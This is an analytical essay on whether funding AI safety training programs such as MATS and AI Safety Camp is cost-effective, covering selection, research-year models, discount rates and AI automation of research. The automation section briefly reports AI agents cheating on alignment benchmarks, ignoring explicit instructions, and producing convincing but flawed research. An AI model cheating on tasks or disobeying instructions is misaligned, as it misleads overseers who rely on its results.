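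An applicant's research record was the most dependable signal. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* identifies reviewers' grades for past publications as useful predictors of both mentor ratings and later publications. People who published before the program tend to publish after it, which helps with selection but also gives reason to suspect that they would have published without MATS.

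A reasonable guess from this evidence is that the correlation between selection and later quality is 0.2 to 0.5. The last scholar admitted would then be worth about 71–88% of the average one. The correlation could be higher, because mentors also use interviews and their own tests, but no one has published a comparison of those results with scholars' later careers.

### Whether mentors want the same people

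The example also assumes that applicants can be ranked in a single order from best to worst, an idea yams rejected. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the application score with the order in which 25 streams ranked their own applicants. The median correlation was 0.20, and the correlations for individual streams ranged from −0.60 to 0.88.

Most of that range is probably noise, since many streams ranked fewer than ten people, and a correlation among six people can easily be 0.5 by chance. Range restriction also lowers the median. But some of the disagreement comes from mentors needing different skills. Streams working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on controlling and overseeing AI models preferred software engineering and soft skills.

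A donor can expect the next scholar to be close to the average one whether mentors disagree because they need different skills or because they are guessing. If they need different skills, the next scholar may be an excellent match for one mentor despite a mediocre overall score, and if they are guessing, the applicants they reject are about as good as those they accept. The critic's case holds only if mentors agree on which applicants are best and are right about them.

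The nearest thing to direct evidence about applicants below the cutoff comes from those who reached mentors despite low scores. MATS advanced 14 people because they did well on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced through the ordinary route. They ranked eight of another 14 whose scores had been too low to advance, mostly through a separate process that one mentor runs. These cases are too few to estimate how many good applicants the score misses, but they show that mentors want some low-scoring applicants.

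The table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts the paper's reason for recommending a fixed minimum score, which is that mentors almost never rank the applicants at the bottom of the shortlist.

| Position on the shortlist, by score | Applicants | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 30% | 173 | 18% |
| Middle 40% | 229 | 17% |
| Top 30% | 173 | 34% |

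Mentors were about as likely to rank someone from the bottom 30% as someone from the middle. Special routes like the two above may partly explain this, since they brought in people with low scores but other strengths. A minimum score at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 people whom at least one mentor wanted.

### Acceptance rates and the trend in quality

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Its staff say scholars' technical ability has risen consistently over the same period, citing mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements.

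A falling acceptance rate is weak evidence of rising quality. The rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply, and people may now apply for the field's prestige and high salaries as well as its cause. MATS had 878 completed applications for winter 2024–25 and about 2,200 applications of all kinds for summer 2026. If most of the additional applicants had no realistic chance of getting in, the competition for places hardly changed.

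Mentor ratings are more informative. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the averages on a ten-point scale.

| Cohort | Scholars rated | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings were flat until summer 2025 and rose in the latest cohort by somewhat more than chance would usually produce. They don't show the consistent improvement that MATS's staff describe, at least not since 2024, but they don't show a decline either. However, the mentors changed between cohorts, and each may judge scholars against others they have recently supervised. If so, the average rating would stay near 7 even if scholars' ability changed.

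Publication rates can't yet show whether the next scholar is as good as the average one. In the same analysis, 94% of alumni whose last stage was the extension after summer 2024 had published something, compared with 14% of those from the winter 2026 cohort, who had had only a few months to publish.

One prominent critic thinks that the median scholar has clearly become worse, and that half of the scholars could not really explain by the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's staff dispute the figure but agree that scholars now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, which they consider an improvement. Mentors increasingly want people who can do machine learning research. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts found part of the criticism fair, but recalled that few people in either cohort were strongly concerned about existential risk.

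The disagreement is mostly about what makes a good scholar. If new mentors ask for engineering skill and MATS finds scholars who have it, mentor ratings could rise while the critic's measure falls. The critic also suspects that the program selects people who are good at getting selected, which a lower acceptance rate would make worse.

Even a clear trend across cohorts would not show whether the next scholar is as good as the average one, because the applicant pool, the mentors and the selection process all changed as the cohorts grew. The summer 2024 cohort may have been both larger and better than earlier ones, as yams reported, but a smaller cohort from the same pool could have been better still. A donor needs to compare a larger and a smaller cohort from the same year. To make that possible, MATS could record which scholars it would have left out with 20 fewer places, then compare their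 mentors' ratings of them with the ratings of the other scholars.

### When a few scholars account for most of the impact

Many people who run training programs believe that a few participants matter more than all the others. MATS's staff have called it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort account for most of its impact. An ML4Good organizer estimated that the best three participants often outweigh the other twelve. In the 2024 exchange, yams guessed that even among people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher, the best might have more than 10,000 times the impact of the least effective.

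Mentors also see large differences in promise. Rocket and colleagues reported that, of 56 scholars from winter 2023–24, mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new AI safety research organization. These are opinions about what scholars could do, and far fewer than 16% have founded an organization. The ratings are still useful because the rarest outcome could also matter most.

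The spread of 1.5 in the example is consistent with such views. The spread has to be about 1.4 for the top five of 60 scholars to produce half of a cohort's value, and about 2.1 for the single best scholar to do so. At a correlation of 0.3, the last scholar admitted is worth 83% of the average with the smaller spread and 75% with the larger one. So if a few scholars produce nearly all the value, that lowers the value of the next place only a little, as long as nobody can reliably tell who those few will be.

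The expected value of a place comes largely from a small chance of a very good outcome. At a correlation of 0.3, the average admit has about a 4% chance of being in the top 1% of applicants by quality. The last admit has about a 3% chance, and a random applicant has a 1% chance.

For the same reason, it is misleading to call the marginal scholar "worse than the median". In the example, the last scholar admitted will probably achieve a little less than the median scholar, but the expected value of admitting them is more than twice what the median scholar achieves, because it includes the chance of an exceptional career. The average scholar's value is also far above the median scholar's. A donor who pictures a typical graduate will therefore undervalue both the average place and the marginal one.

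How a program expands can undermine this argument. The chance of an exceptional result depends on the scholar having a capable mentor, enough freedom to try something unusual and time to follow it up. If a larger cohort means less attention for everyone, the best scholars are affected too. One participant in the exchange predicted in 2024 that a larger program would put off top people, because they care more about the quality of their colleagues than the number. Another thought a larger cohort could help scholars in small research areas find collaborators with the same interests. Neither had data, but if the first is right, adding a place does more harm than the gap between the last scholar and the average one suggests, because it also lowers the average.

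Extreme inequality also makes past results hard to interpret. With a spread of 1.5, the best 1% of scholars produce about a fifth of all value, so the estimated average for a cohort of 100 depends heavily on whether one person happened to be in it. Only 46% of MATS's alumni answered the 2024 survey, and its result would also change a lot depending on whether the most successful one replied.

The standard error of the average value is about 29% for a cohort of 100 but about 92% for a group of ten. Most groups of ten will not include an exceptional scholar, so their average will fall below the true mean. Occasionally, the average will be several times too high. A donor who pays for ten places and sees no remarkable results therefore learns very little about whether the places were worth funding.

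This also makes it hard to measure the gap between marginal and average scholars from their achievements. Detecting an 18% difference in average value would take around 4,000 scholars in each group, about nine times as many people as MATS had trained in its first ten cohorts. Comparing mentor ratings or the share who stay in research would take fewer people, because neither varies by a factor of thousands. But these measures treat an ordinary success and an extraordinary one as nearly equal, so they would miss most of the difference if marginal scholars rarely have extraordinary successes.

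## Counting research years instead of researchers

Counting researchers treats someone who spends a year on a minor benchmark the same as someone who leads a research group for twenty years. It also doesn't account for whether the work starts next month or after a six-year PhD. A donor comparing a program for undergraduates with one for experienced engineers needs a unit that reflects these differences.

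In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs courses, competitions and conference events, commissioned models built around such a unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). The modelers applied them to seven programs, including several run by CAIS. They called the results a starting point for discussion and wrote that most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

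### The CAIS model

One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (50 weeks of 40 hours), done now by a research scientist who is at peak productivity and has average ability for the machine learning community. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep AI models from failing on inputs designed to fool them.

Three weights, for researcher type, ability and relevance, convert other work into this unit. The weight for researcher type is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. The weight for ability is the number of hours of an average researcher's work that CAIS would trade for one hour of this person's. The weight for relevance compares topics in the same way. CAIS rated research on trojans (hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model) at 10, work on making AI systems averse to gaining power at 100,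 and topics with little bearing on safety at 0.

The expected QARYs from one participant are then

QARYs = e × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × q(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt

where e is the weight for researcher type and a the weight for ability. For each moment t, in years from now, h is the share of a full-time year spent on research, r is relevance, q is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for later work, and s is the chance that the person is still in AI. A program's benefit is the difference between its participants' QARYs with and without the program. Dividing that by the cost in millions of dollars gives cost-effectiveness in QARYs per $1 million.

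The subtraction compares whole careers, so it covers both additionality and acceleration. A program also gets credit for moving an established researcher to a more relevant topic, which adds nothing to a head count. But the model assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. By the same logic, a MATS scholar who goes on to found an organization would count only for the research they do themselves.

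### Undergraduate stipends, step by step

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works on adversarial robustness for 58 years, from graduation in two years until retirement in 60. That is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the program, they would work on something irrelevant to safety, which counts as zero. The program therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

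The real program, a scholarship, connects undergraduates with safety research projects and pays them a stipend. With a budget of $50,000 and the same 1.16 QARYs per student, it produces 28 QARYs. This implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. The modelers then replaced the simple assumptions one group at a time.

| Factors included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
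| Chance and type of research career | 130 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field, discount for later work | 17 | 340 |

The second row replaces the 2% chance with separate chances of pursuing safety seriously, entering a top PhD program and getting a research job. On average, someone who finishes a PhD counts as about 0.67 of a scientist. The small chance of becoming a professor could account for much of that figure, since a 4% chance would contribute 0.4 of the 0.67.

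The students have about average ability, so the sevenfold increase in the third row comes almost entirely from relevance. The modelers assumed that the program moves students toward topics far more relevant than adversarial robustness.

The last row is about 50 times lower, mainly because most of this research is years away. For someone who works from year 2 to year 60, the discount alone reduces 58 years to about three. The final estimate is about 0.7 QARYs per student, which is still a good result for $2,000.

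### From 4.7 to 29,000

The same method gave the following results for the seven programs and for two baselines in which the money pays a researcher directly.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
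| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The best program appears to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. CAIS had an interest in its own events doing well, but its summer course, which it had already discontinued, came second to last. The Atlas figure is the least reliable, because Atlas's organizers were too busy to help with the inputs and the model ignores the fellowship's aims besides safety research. The modelers tried to compensate by choosing optimistic values for Atlas. The fellowship's main problem was its cost, roughly $80,000 per student.

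One reader could not see how a single year of the baseline scientist's work could equal 84 years. Another worked out most of the answer, and one of the modelers confirmed it. The scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and moves from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which have a relevance of 10. Multiplying these gives 100, which falls to 84 after accounting for discounting and slightly less than peak productivity. For the PhD student, the rough calculation is 100 × 0.1 (researcher type) × 0.5 (productivity) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (discounting) = 12.5, while the exact inputs give 8.7.

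The comparison with the training programs depends heavily on that tenfold ability. If the scientist were of average ability, like the undergraduates, the baseline would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than the summer course. A funder who knows the field well may be able to find exceptional scientists, but could presumably find better students too. One reader who looked for the source of the tenfold figure in the published code found every ability setting equal to one.

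The baselines' costs also include a full salary, and their QARYs stop when the funding ends, while a student's QARYs can accumulate for decades as someone else pays the salary. For a funder who will later pay the same people's salaries, this makes the training programs look cheaper than they are.

### Half a research year from a conference social

The estimate for the NeurIPS social drew the sharpest questions. The model includes about 312 attendees, counting anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The estimated 150 QARYs therefore come to roughly half a year of research per attendee, at a cost of $17 per person.

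A reader who went through the code found that the social raises the average relevance of attendees' research by 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. The increase seemed to come from assuming that 103 people each gain 0.2, averaged over 400 attendees. The reader was surprised that one social event would have so large an effect and asked where the 103 came from.

One of the modelers explained the general procedure to another critic. The modelers had asked people who knew the events what participants worked on before and afterward, then weighted the answers by CAIS's own view of each topic. The critic replied that this didn't explain why those people believed their numbers. The modelers called the procedure "not a robust method" and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

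The modelers argued that the ranking of the events barely depends on these guesses, because the assumed effects on relevance differ by a factor of about 2 between events, whereas cost per participant differs by a factor of 20 and average researcher type by a factor of 7. Their argument holds only if the guesses are wrong by similar amounts. If the social's real effect were a hundredth of the assumed one, it would produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, a little less than the undergraduate stipends.

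A large donor could not buy many QARYs at the social's price. A million dollars would pay for about 190 socials, but the same few hundred people would keep attending.

The modelers varied other inputs and called their results for student programs "surprisingly stable", but most of the changes to the inputs were small. For example, they raised and lowered the chances of getting a research job by only about a third. They acknowledged that two plausible views of relevance could lead to results a thousand times apart. A donor who disagrees with CAIS about which topics matter can use the formula but should not rely on the table.

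### The research discount rate

The research discount rate is the percentage of its value that a year of research loses if it starts one year later. The CAIS model uses 20%. The modelers justified this rate by noting that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work is more neglected and has more influence on what follows. One more person matters more in a field of 3 than in a field of 300. They suggested that interpretability research might have 20% more researchers today if it had started a year earlier. They also thought 30% was plausible, especially if advanced AI is coming soon.

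Their argument implies a discount rate that depends on how fast the field grows. If the value of one more researcher falls in proportion to the size of the field, a field that grows 25% a year has a discount rate of 20%, since 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. A field that doubles every year has a rate of 50%. Neither growth rate can last for decades, so the argument gives little support for a constant 20% discount rate over a 60-year career.

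At a discount rate δ, n years of work that start now are worth

1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹ = [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] ÷ δ

if each year counts at its value on its first day. At 20%, ten years are worth about 4.5 and an endless career is worth 5. The thirty years after the first ten therefore add only about half a year. A delay of three years multiplies everything by 0.8³ = 0.51, so it halves the value.

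| Discount rate | Three years of work | Ten years of work | Endless career | Effect of a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 10 | no limit | none |
| 10% | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 | −27% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 | −49% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | −66% |
| −20% (later work is worth more) | 3.6 | 26 | no limit | +73% |

The last row represents the opposite view, that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than researchers have today. This view has some merit, since nobody could have tested in 2023 how well 2026's AI agents do alignment research. The modelers answered that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking that people could study, and that benchmarks stay useful when the underlying technology changes.

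If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, six years of research done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD, equal one year done today. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, 0.23 years are enough, a difference of a factor of 26. A donor's choice between programs for students and programs for professionals can therefore depend on the discount rate they use. The rate matters less when comparing two programs for students of the same age. The university group is the exception among the student programs in the model. It ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones, because some of its members are PhD students who already do research.

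With discounting, an earlier start also counts for someone who would have entered the field anyway. If a program lets them begin a four-year career six months sooner and they leave six months sooner, the program adds about 0.3 discounted years. If they still leave on the original date, it adds about 0.5.

### Converting AI Safety Camp's researchers into QARYs

When a reader of the Arb Research study pointed to the CAIS model, Holton tried to put AI Safety Camp on the same scale. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of quality-adjusted and time-discounted research, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million (10 ÷ $30,000). The model's final figure for CAIS's summer course is 19, although Holton thought the two estimates were similar. The camp's 333 is closer to the 270 that the course had before the modelers included relevance and discounting.

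Another reader thought the estimate was far too high for two reasons. Some of the camp's alumni become research engineers, who count for only a tenth of a scientist. And at a 20% discount rate, ten discounted years is impossible, since even an endless career is worth five. Holton accepted both points, assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists, and ignored the rest:

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

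Holton added that many of the camp's participants need time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve the figure again, to about 38.

The corrected number still isn't on the same scale as CAIS's table, because it gives every researcher a relevance of 1. If they worked on topics that CAIS rates at 10, the camp would produce 750 QARYs per $1 million, or 380 with the delay. But the calculation assumes that they all stay for ten years at peak productivity. It also uses the $30,000 figure, although Holton and Yagudin estimated anywhere from $6,000 to $60,000. That range alone would move the 75 to between 38 and 375. The conversion is useful mainly because it shows how much a claim about research years adds to a claim about researchers, since two corrections removed more than three quarters of the original value.

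### How much of a researcher's work AI can do

In 2023, it was reasonable to model a research career as lasting until retirement. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of junior researchers' work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, the labor in one QARY, in about another 22 months.

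AI agents may be less useful in an actual laboratory than benchmarks suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths and slower growth. OpenAI's own figures are lower than the benchmark results but are also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

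The most direct evidence about safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery of users, in small language models. Working in groups of five for up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on benchmarks and built on one another's results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

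For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. They submitted ideas for seven problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, excluding training hardware, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea.

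The contest was uneven because the agents could test and improve their methods while the people got one attempt, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. But they found that agents did no better when starting from a human idea, which suggests that the agents didn't need an experienced person to guide them on this kind of problem.

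AI has been weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for a coin toss. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about after discussing their disagreements. People would presumably agree less on closer cases, so their advantage over models could be smaller there. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so we don't know how often the researchers' choices were right.

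### If a career lasts three useful years

Suppose a scholar can contribute to safety research for only three more years before AI systems do the work as well without them. At the 20% discount rate, those years are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 discounted years, a little over half of the 4.5 for ten years. In the earlier example, in which an added researcher cost $333,000, the cost per discounted year rises from about $75,000 to about $137,000.

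The discount rate had already removed most of the value of later years, which limits this loss. Someone who chose a high rate because they expect AI to replace researchers would be counting that risk twice if they also shortened the career for the same reason. Three years at a 20% discount rate are worth as much as an endless career at 41%.

Delays become much more expensive if the three years start now for everyone, whether or not they have finished training.

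| People remain useful for | Start now | Start in one year | Start in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Five more years | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Three more years | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

A year of training and job search reduces the value by 22% in the first row and 41% in the last. Programs whose participants still have a degree to finish lose nearly all their value. Starting sooner also matters more when there are fewer useful years. In the earlier cohort, 15 of 100 scholars were added researchers and 65 started six months sooner. The earlier starts account for about a third of the total value with ten-year careers and almost half with three useful years.

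Even three years may be an overestimate. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A scholar who joined MATS in June 2027 and took a six-month extension would finish about a month before then. However, OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, and a company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed.

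AI progress is also speeding up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, which summarizes a METR investigation, reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. At double speed, a capability once expected in six years would arrive in three.

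### Whether human judgment becomes worth more

Automation could instead make each human researcher more valuable. When agents can run experiments cheaply, a person who picks the right question can produce far more research. If a researcher's contribution doubled each year for three years, those years would be worth 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.64 ≈ 5.2, more than an endless career without AI. The doubling is hypothetical, but the example shows that a short career need not be worth less.

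frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a division of labor along these lines. AI would take over tasks with a measurable result, and people would work out how AI could cause harm, design new measures and interpret surprising findings. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that people still have an advantage in this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025. The models identified the topics that researchers studied in 2026 but rarely the concrete approaches,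 and experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed.

Agents also struggled to carry out open-ended projects. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team gave them the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them based on poor data, and the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. These reviewers knew the work came from AI and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents also ignored explicit instructions and left more than half of one budget unspent.

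Checking AI's work may also require more people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't safe. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of their agents' runs for cheating, on problems where cheating is relatively easy to detect. But the paper warns that people may miss such errors too, so more reviewers would help only if they were good enough to notice them.

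It is unclear how long the human advantage will last. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with an AI assistant. Researchers in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea, but one interviewee had "no confidence" that humans would stay ahead for long.

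*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts at choosing experiments for eight open-ended tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months. So humans have already lost their advantage in one kind of research judgment, at least where experiments give quick feedback. Their advantage seems more secure in deciding what to study and whether a result matters for safety, but it is also hardest to measure there.

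Even if good judgment becomes more valuable, a new scholar may not have it yet. The agents beat researchers who had 2.5 years of experience on average. Someone who starts in mid-2027 would reach that level around the end of 2029, with little left of the three useful years. If scholars now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, as MATS staff say, they are also practicing the part of research at which AI is improving fastest.

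But some scholars do valuable work almost immediately. Chen and Baig were in Anthropic's fellowship program when they led their studies. A scholar doesn't need years of experience to contribute if experienced colleagues help choose the question, and research done during the program loses little value to discounting or automation. This favors people who can start soon and programs with strong mentors.

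It also raises the cost of training. A person's judgment is worth more only if they have AI agents to direct, and a typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. MATS offers technical scholars at most $16,000 a month for computing in winter 2027, which would last about a week at that rate.

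## What else the money could buy

One more place at MATS costs about $40,800. The same money would fund an independent researcher for six months at 2024 rates, or cover a typical OpenAI researcher's AI use for 17 days. Larger donors can also start organizations or hire people to find good grants. Training is worth funding only if it would achieve more than these alternatives.

### What grantmakers thought a researcher was worth

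Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran the 2024 grantmaking survey that valued an extra researcher at $125,000. According to *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 61 people replied. Alexander dropped 11 of them, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the instructions.

Respondents managed very different sums, so a dollar meant different things to them. Alexander therefore used extra graduates of a program like MATS as the unit. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. At the median, respondents valued this as much as eight extra researchers, which gives the $125,000 per researcher (rounded to $100,000).

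Readers worked out what the other medians implied.

| Good | Value in extra researchers | Value at $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Improving US AI policy by five percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |
| An extraordinary policy specialist | 15 | $1.9 million |
| A technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| A good maker of explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
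| A typical policy specialist | 0.7 | $87,500 |

One reader thought the value for US policy was far too low, since the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another mostly agreed, but noted that the best think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. Respondents were unsure whether some of the goods meant a year of work or a whole career. A reader who analyzed the raw data found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. This suggests that respondents' views were coherent, though not necessarily right.

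A MATS place then cost $20,000 to $25,000, which makes a researcher worth $100,000 look like a bargain. But the $100,000 is the value of an extra researcher, while the lower figure is the price of a place. The two are comparable only if every place produces a researcher who would not otherwise exist. If V is the value of an added researcher, q the quality of the next scholar compared with the average one, and c the cost of the place, the place is worth buying when additionality is above

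c ÷ (q × V)

At $40,800 per place, $125,000 per researcher and a quality of 82%, the threshold for additionality is 40%. In the earlier example, additionality was 15%, or equivalent to about 21% if we count the time saved by people who would have entered the field anyway. On those figures, a good grantmaker would have a better use for the money.

If their answers were consistent, the respondents can't have thought that adding a researcher cost as little as $25,000. In 2024, $1 million would have paid for 40 MATS places at $25,000 each. If each place had added a researcher, the $1 million would have been worth at least 40 researchers to a good grantmaker, but the respondents valued it at eight. Their answer makes sense if only one place in five adds a researcher, or if MATS could not have found mentors for 40 more scholars. The respondents may also have guessed each value separately and never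 compared them.

The reader who objected to the comparison thought MATS probably should get more money, but that the ratio didn't show it. The person who had posted the ratio, yams, agreed that it was "a data point and not an argument".

### Hiring a researcher or training one

In 2024, Holton and Yagudin gave AI Safety Camp's donors a simpler choice between paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year and creating a new one for about $40,000. The $80,000 came from a rough calculation based on Long-Term Future Fund grants, which mostly supported individuals and small projects. The $40,000 is a rounded figure for the camp, somewhat above the $12,000 to $30,000 in their summary.

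They tentatively concluded that creating researchers was slightly better, but warned that this depended on the quality of the new researchers, which they had not measured. The same fund's grants for people learning to do safety research cost $53,000 a year per person, so the camp looked cheap even if every grant had produced a new researcher.

Holton and Yagudin also argued that the two kinds of spending complement each other. Training programs "push" people through a stage of their career, while jobs and prizes "pull" them by rewarding those who have finished it. Jobs are expensive to fund. They put salaries at $60,000 for a junior independent researcher, $200,000 to $300,000 at private organizations, and up to $1 million at OpenAI or Anthropic, including shares. But trained researchers do little research without jobs, and those jobs can't be filled without qualified applicants, so a donor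 can't rank training against salaries without knowing whether jobs or applicants are lacking.

The comparison also depends on who pays the new researcher after the training. If a company or government does, the donor gets all the later research for the price of the training, but if philanthropy does, donors must also fund the researcher's salary. The table assumes that an added researcher stays for five years at $80,000 a year.

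| Who pays the salary | Cost to donors per research year, if adding a researcher costs $40,000 | The same, if it costs $333,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, for all five years | $88,000 | $147,000 |
| Philanthropy for half the time | $48,000 | $107,000 |
| Companies or governments | $8,000 | $67,000 |

Funding an existing researcher costs $80,000 a year and requires no training. When philanthropy pays all the salaries, even the cheaper kind of training is less cost-effective than funding existing researchers, unless those worth funding already have money. At $333,000, the figure from the earlier example, training is more cost-effective only if others pay for most of the new researcher's career.

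But the $80,000 has an additionality problem too, because some existing researchers would find another grant or a job in the field if the donor said no. If half of them would, each added year costs $160,000, more than any figure in the table.

An alumnus's later research costs a donor nothing if an AI company pays the salary, but a donor who values independent research may also get less of it, even though the alumnus still counts as a safety researcher. AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits or universities. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim puts median pay for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and pay for an entry-level research economist at Anthropic at nearly three times that. Hashim worries that the companies are hiring the outside experts best placed to criticize them.

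Government funding is also growing. The Alignment Project, a fund set up by Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million for independent research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. A MATS graduate who wins one of these grants costs philanthropists nothing. But because the fund is fixed, the graduate takes the place of the next applicant on the list, and the field gains only the difference in value between the two projects. OpenAI's contribution, however, pays for additional projects that the institute has already vetted.

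### Whether money, mentors or jobs are scarce

In a hypothetical field, donors have money for 100 junior researchers, 90 trained people want the jobs, and supervisors have time for only 60, so 60 get hired. Training more people or raising more money would not add any researchers, but a new supervisor who can take five juniors would add five. With six such supervisors, all 90 candidates would have jobs, and the number of trained people would then be the limit.

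MATS argued in 2024 that mentorship was the tightest limit on its work, but its mentor applications seem to contradict this. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 would-be mentors applied, asking for 223 scholars in total, while MATS expected to take 80 scholars.

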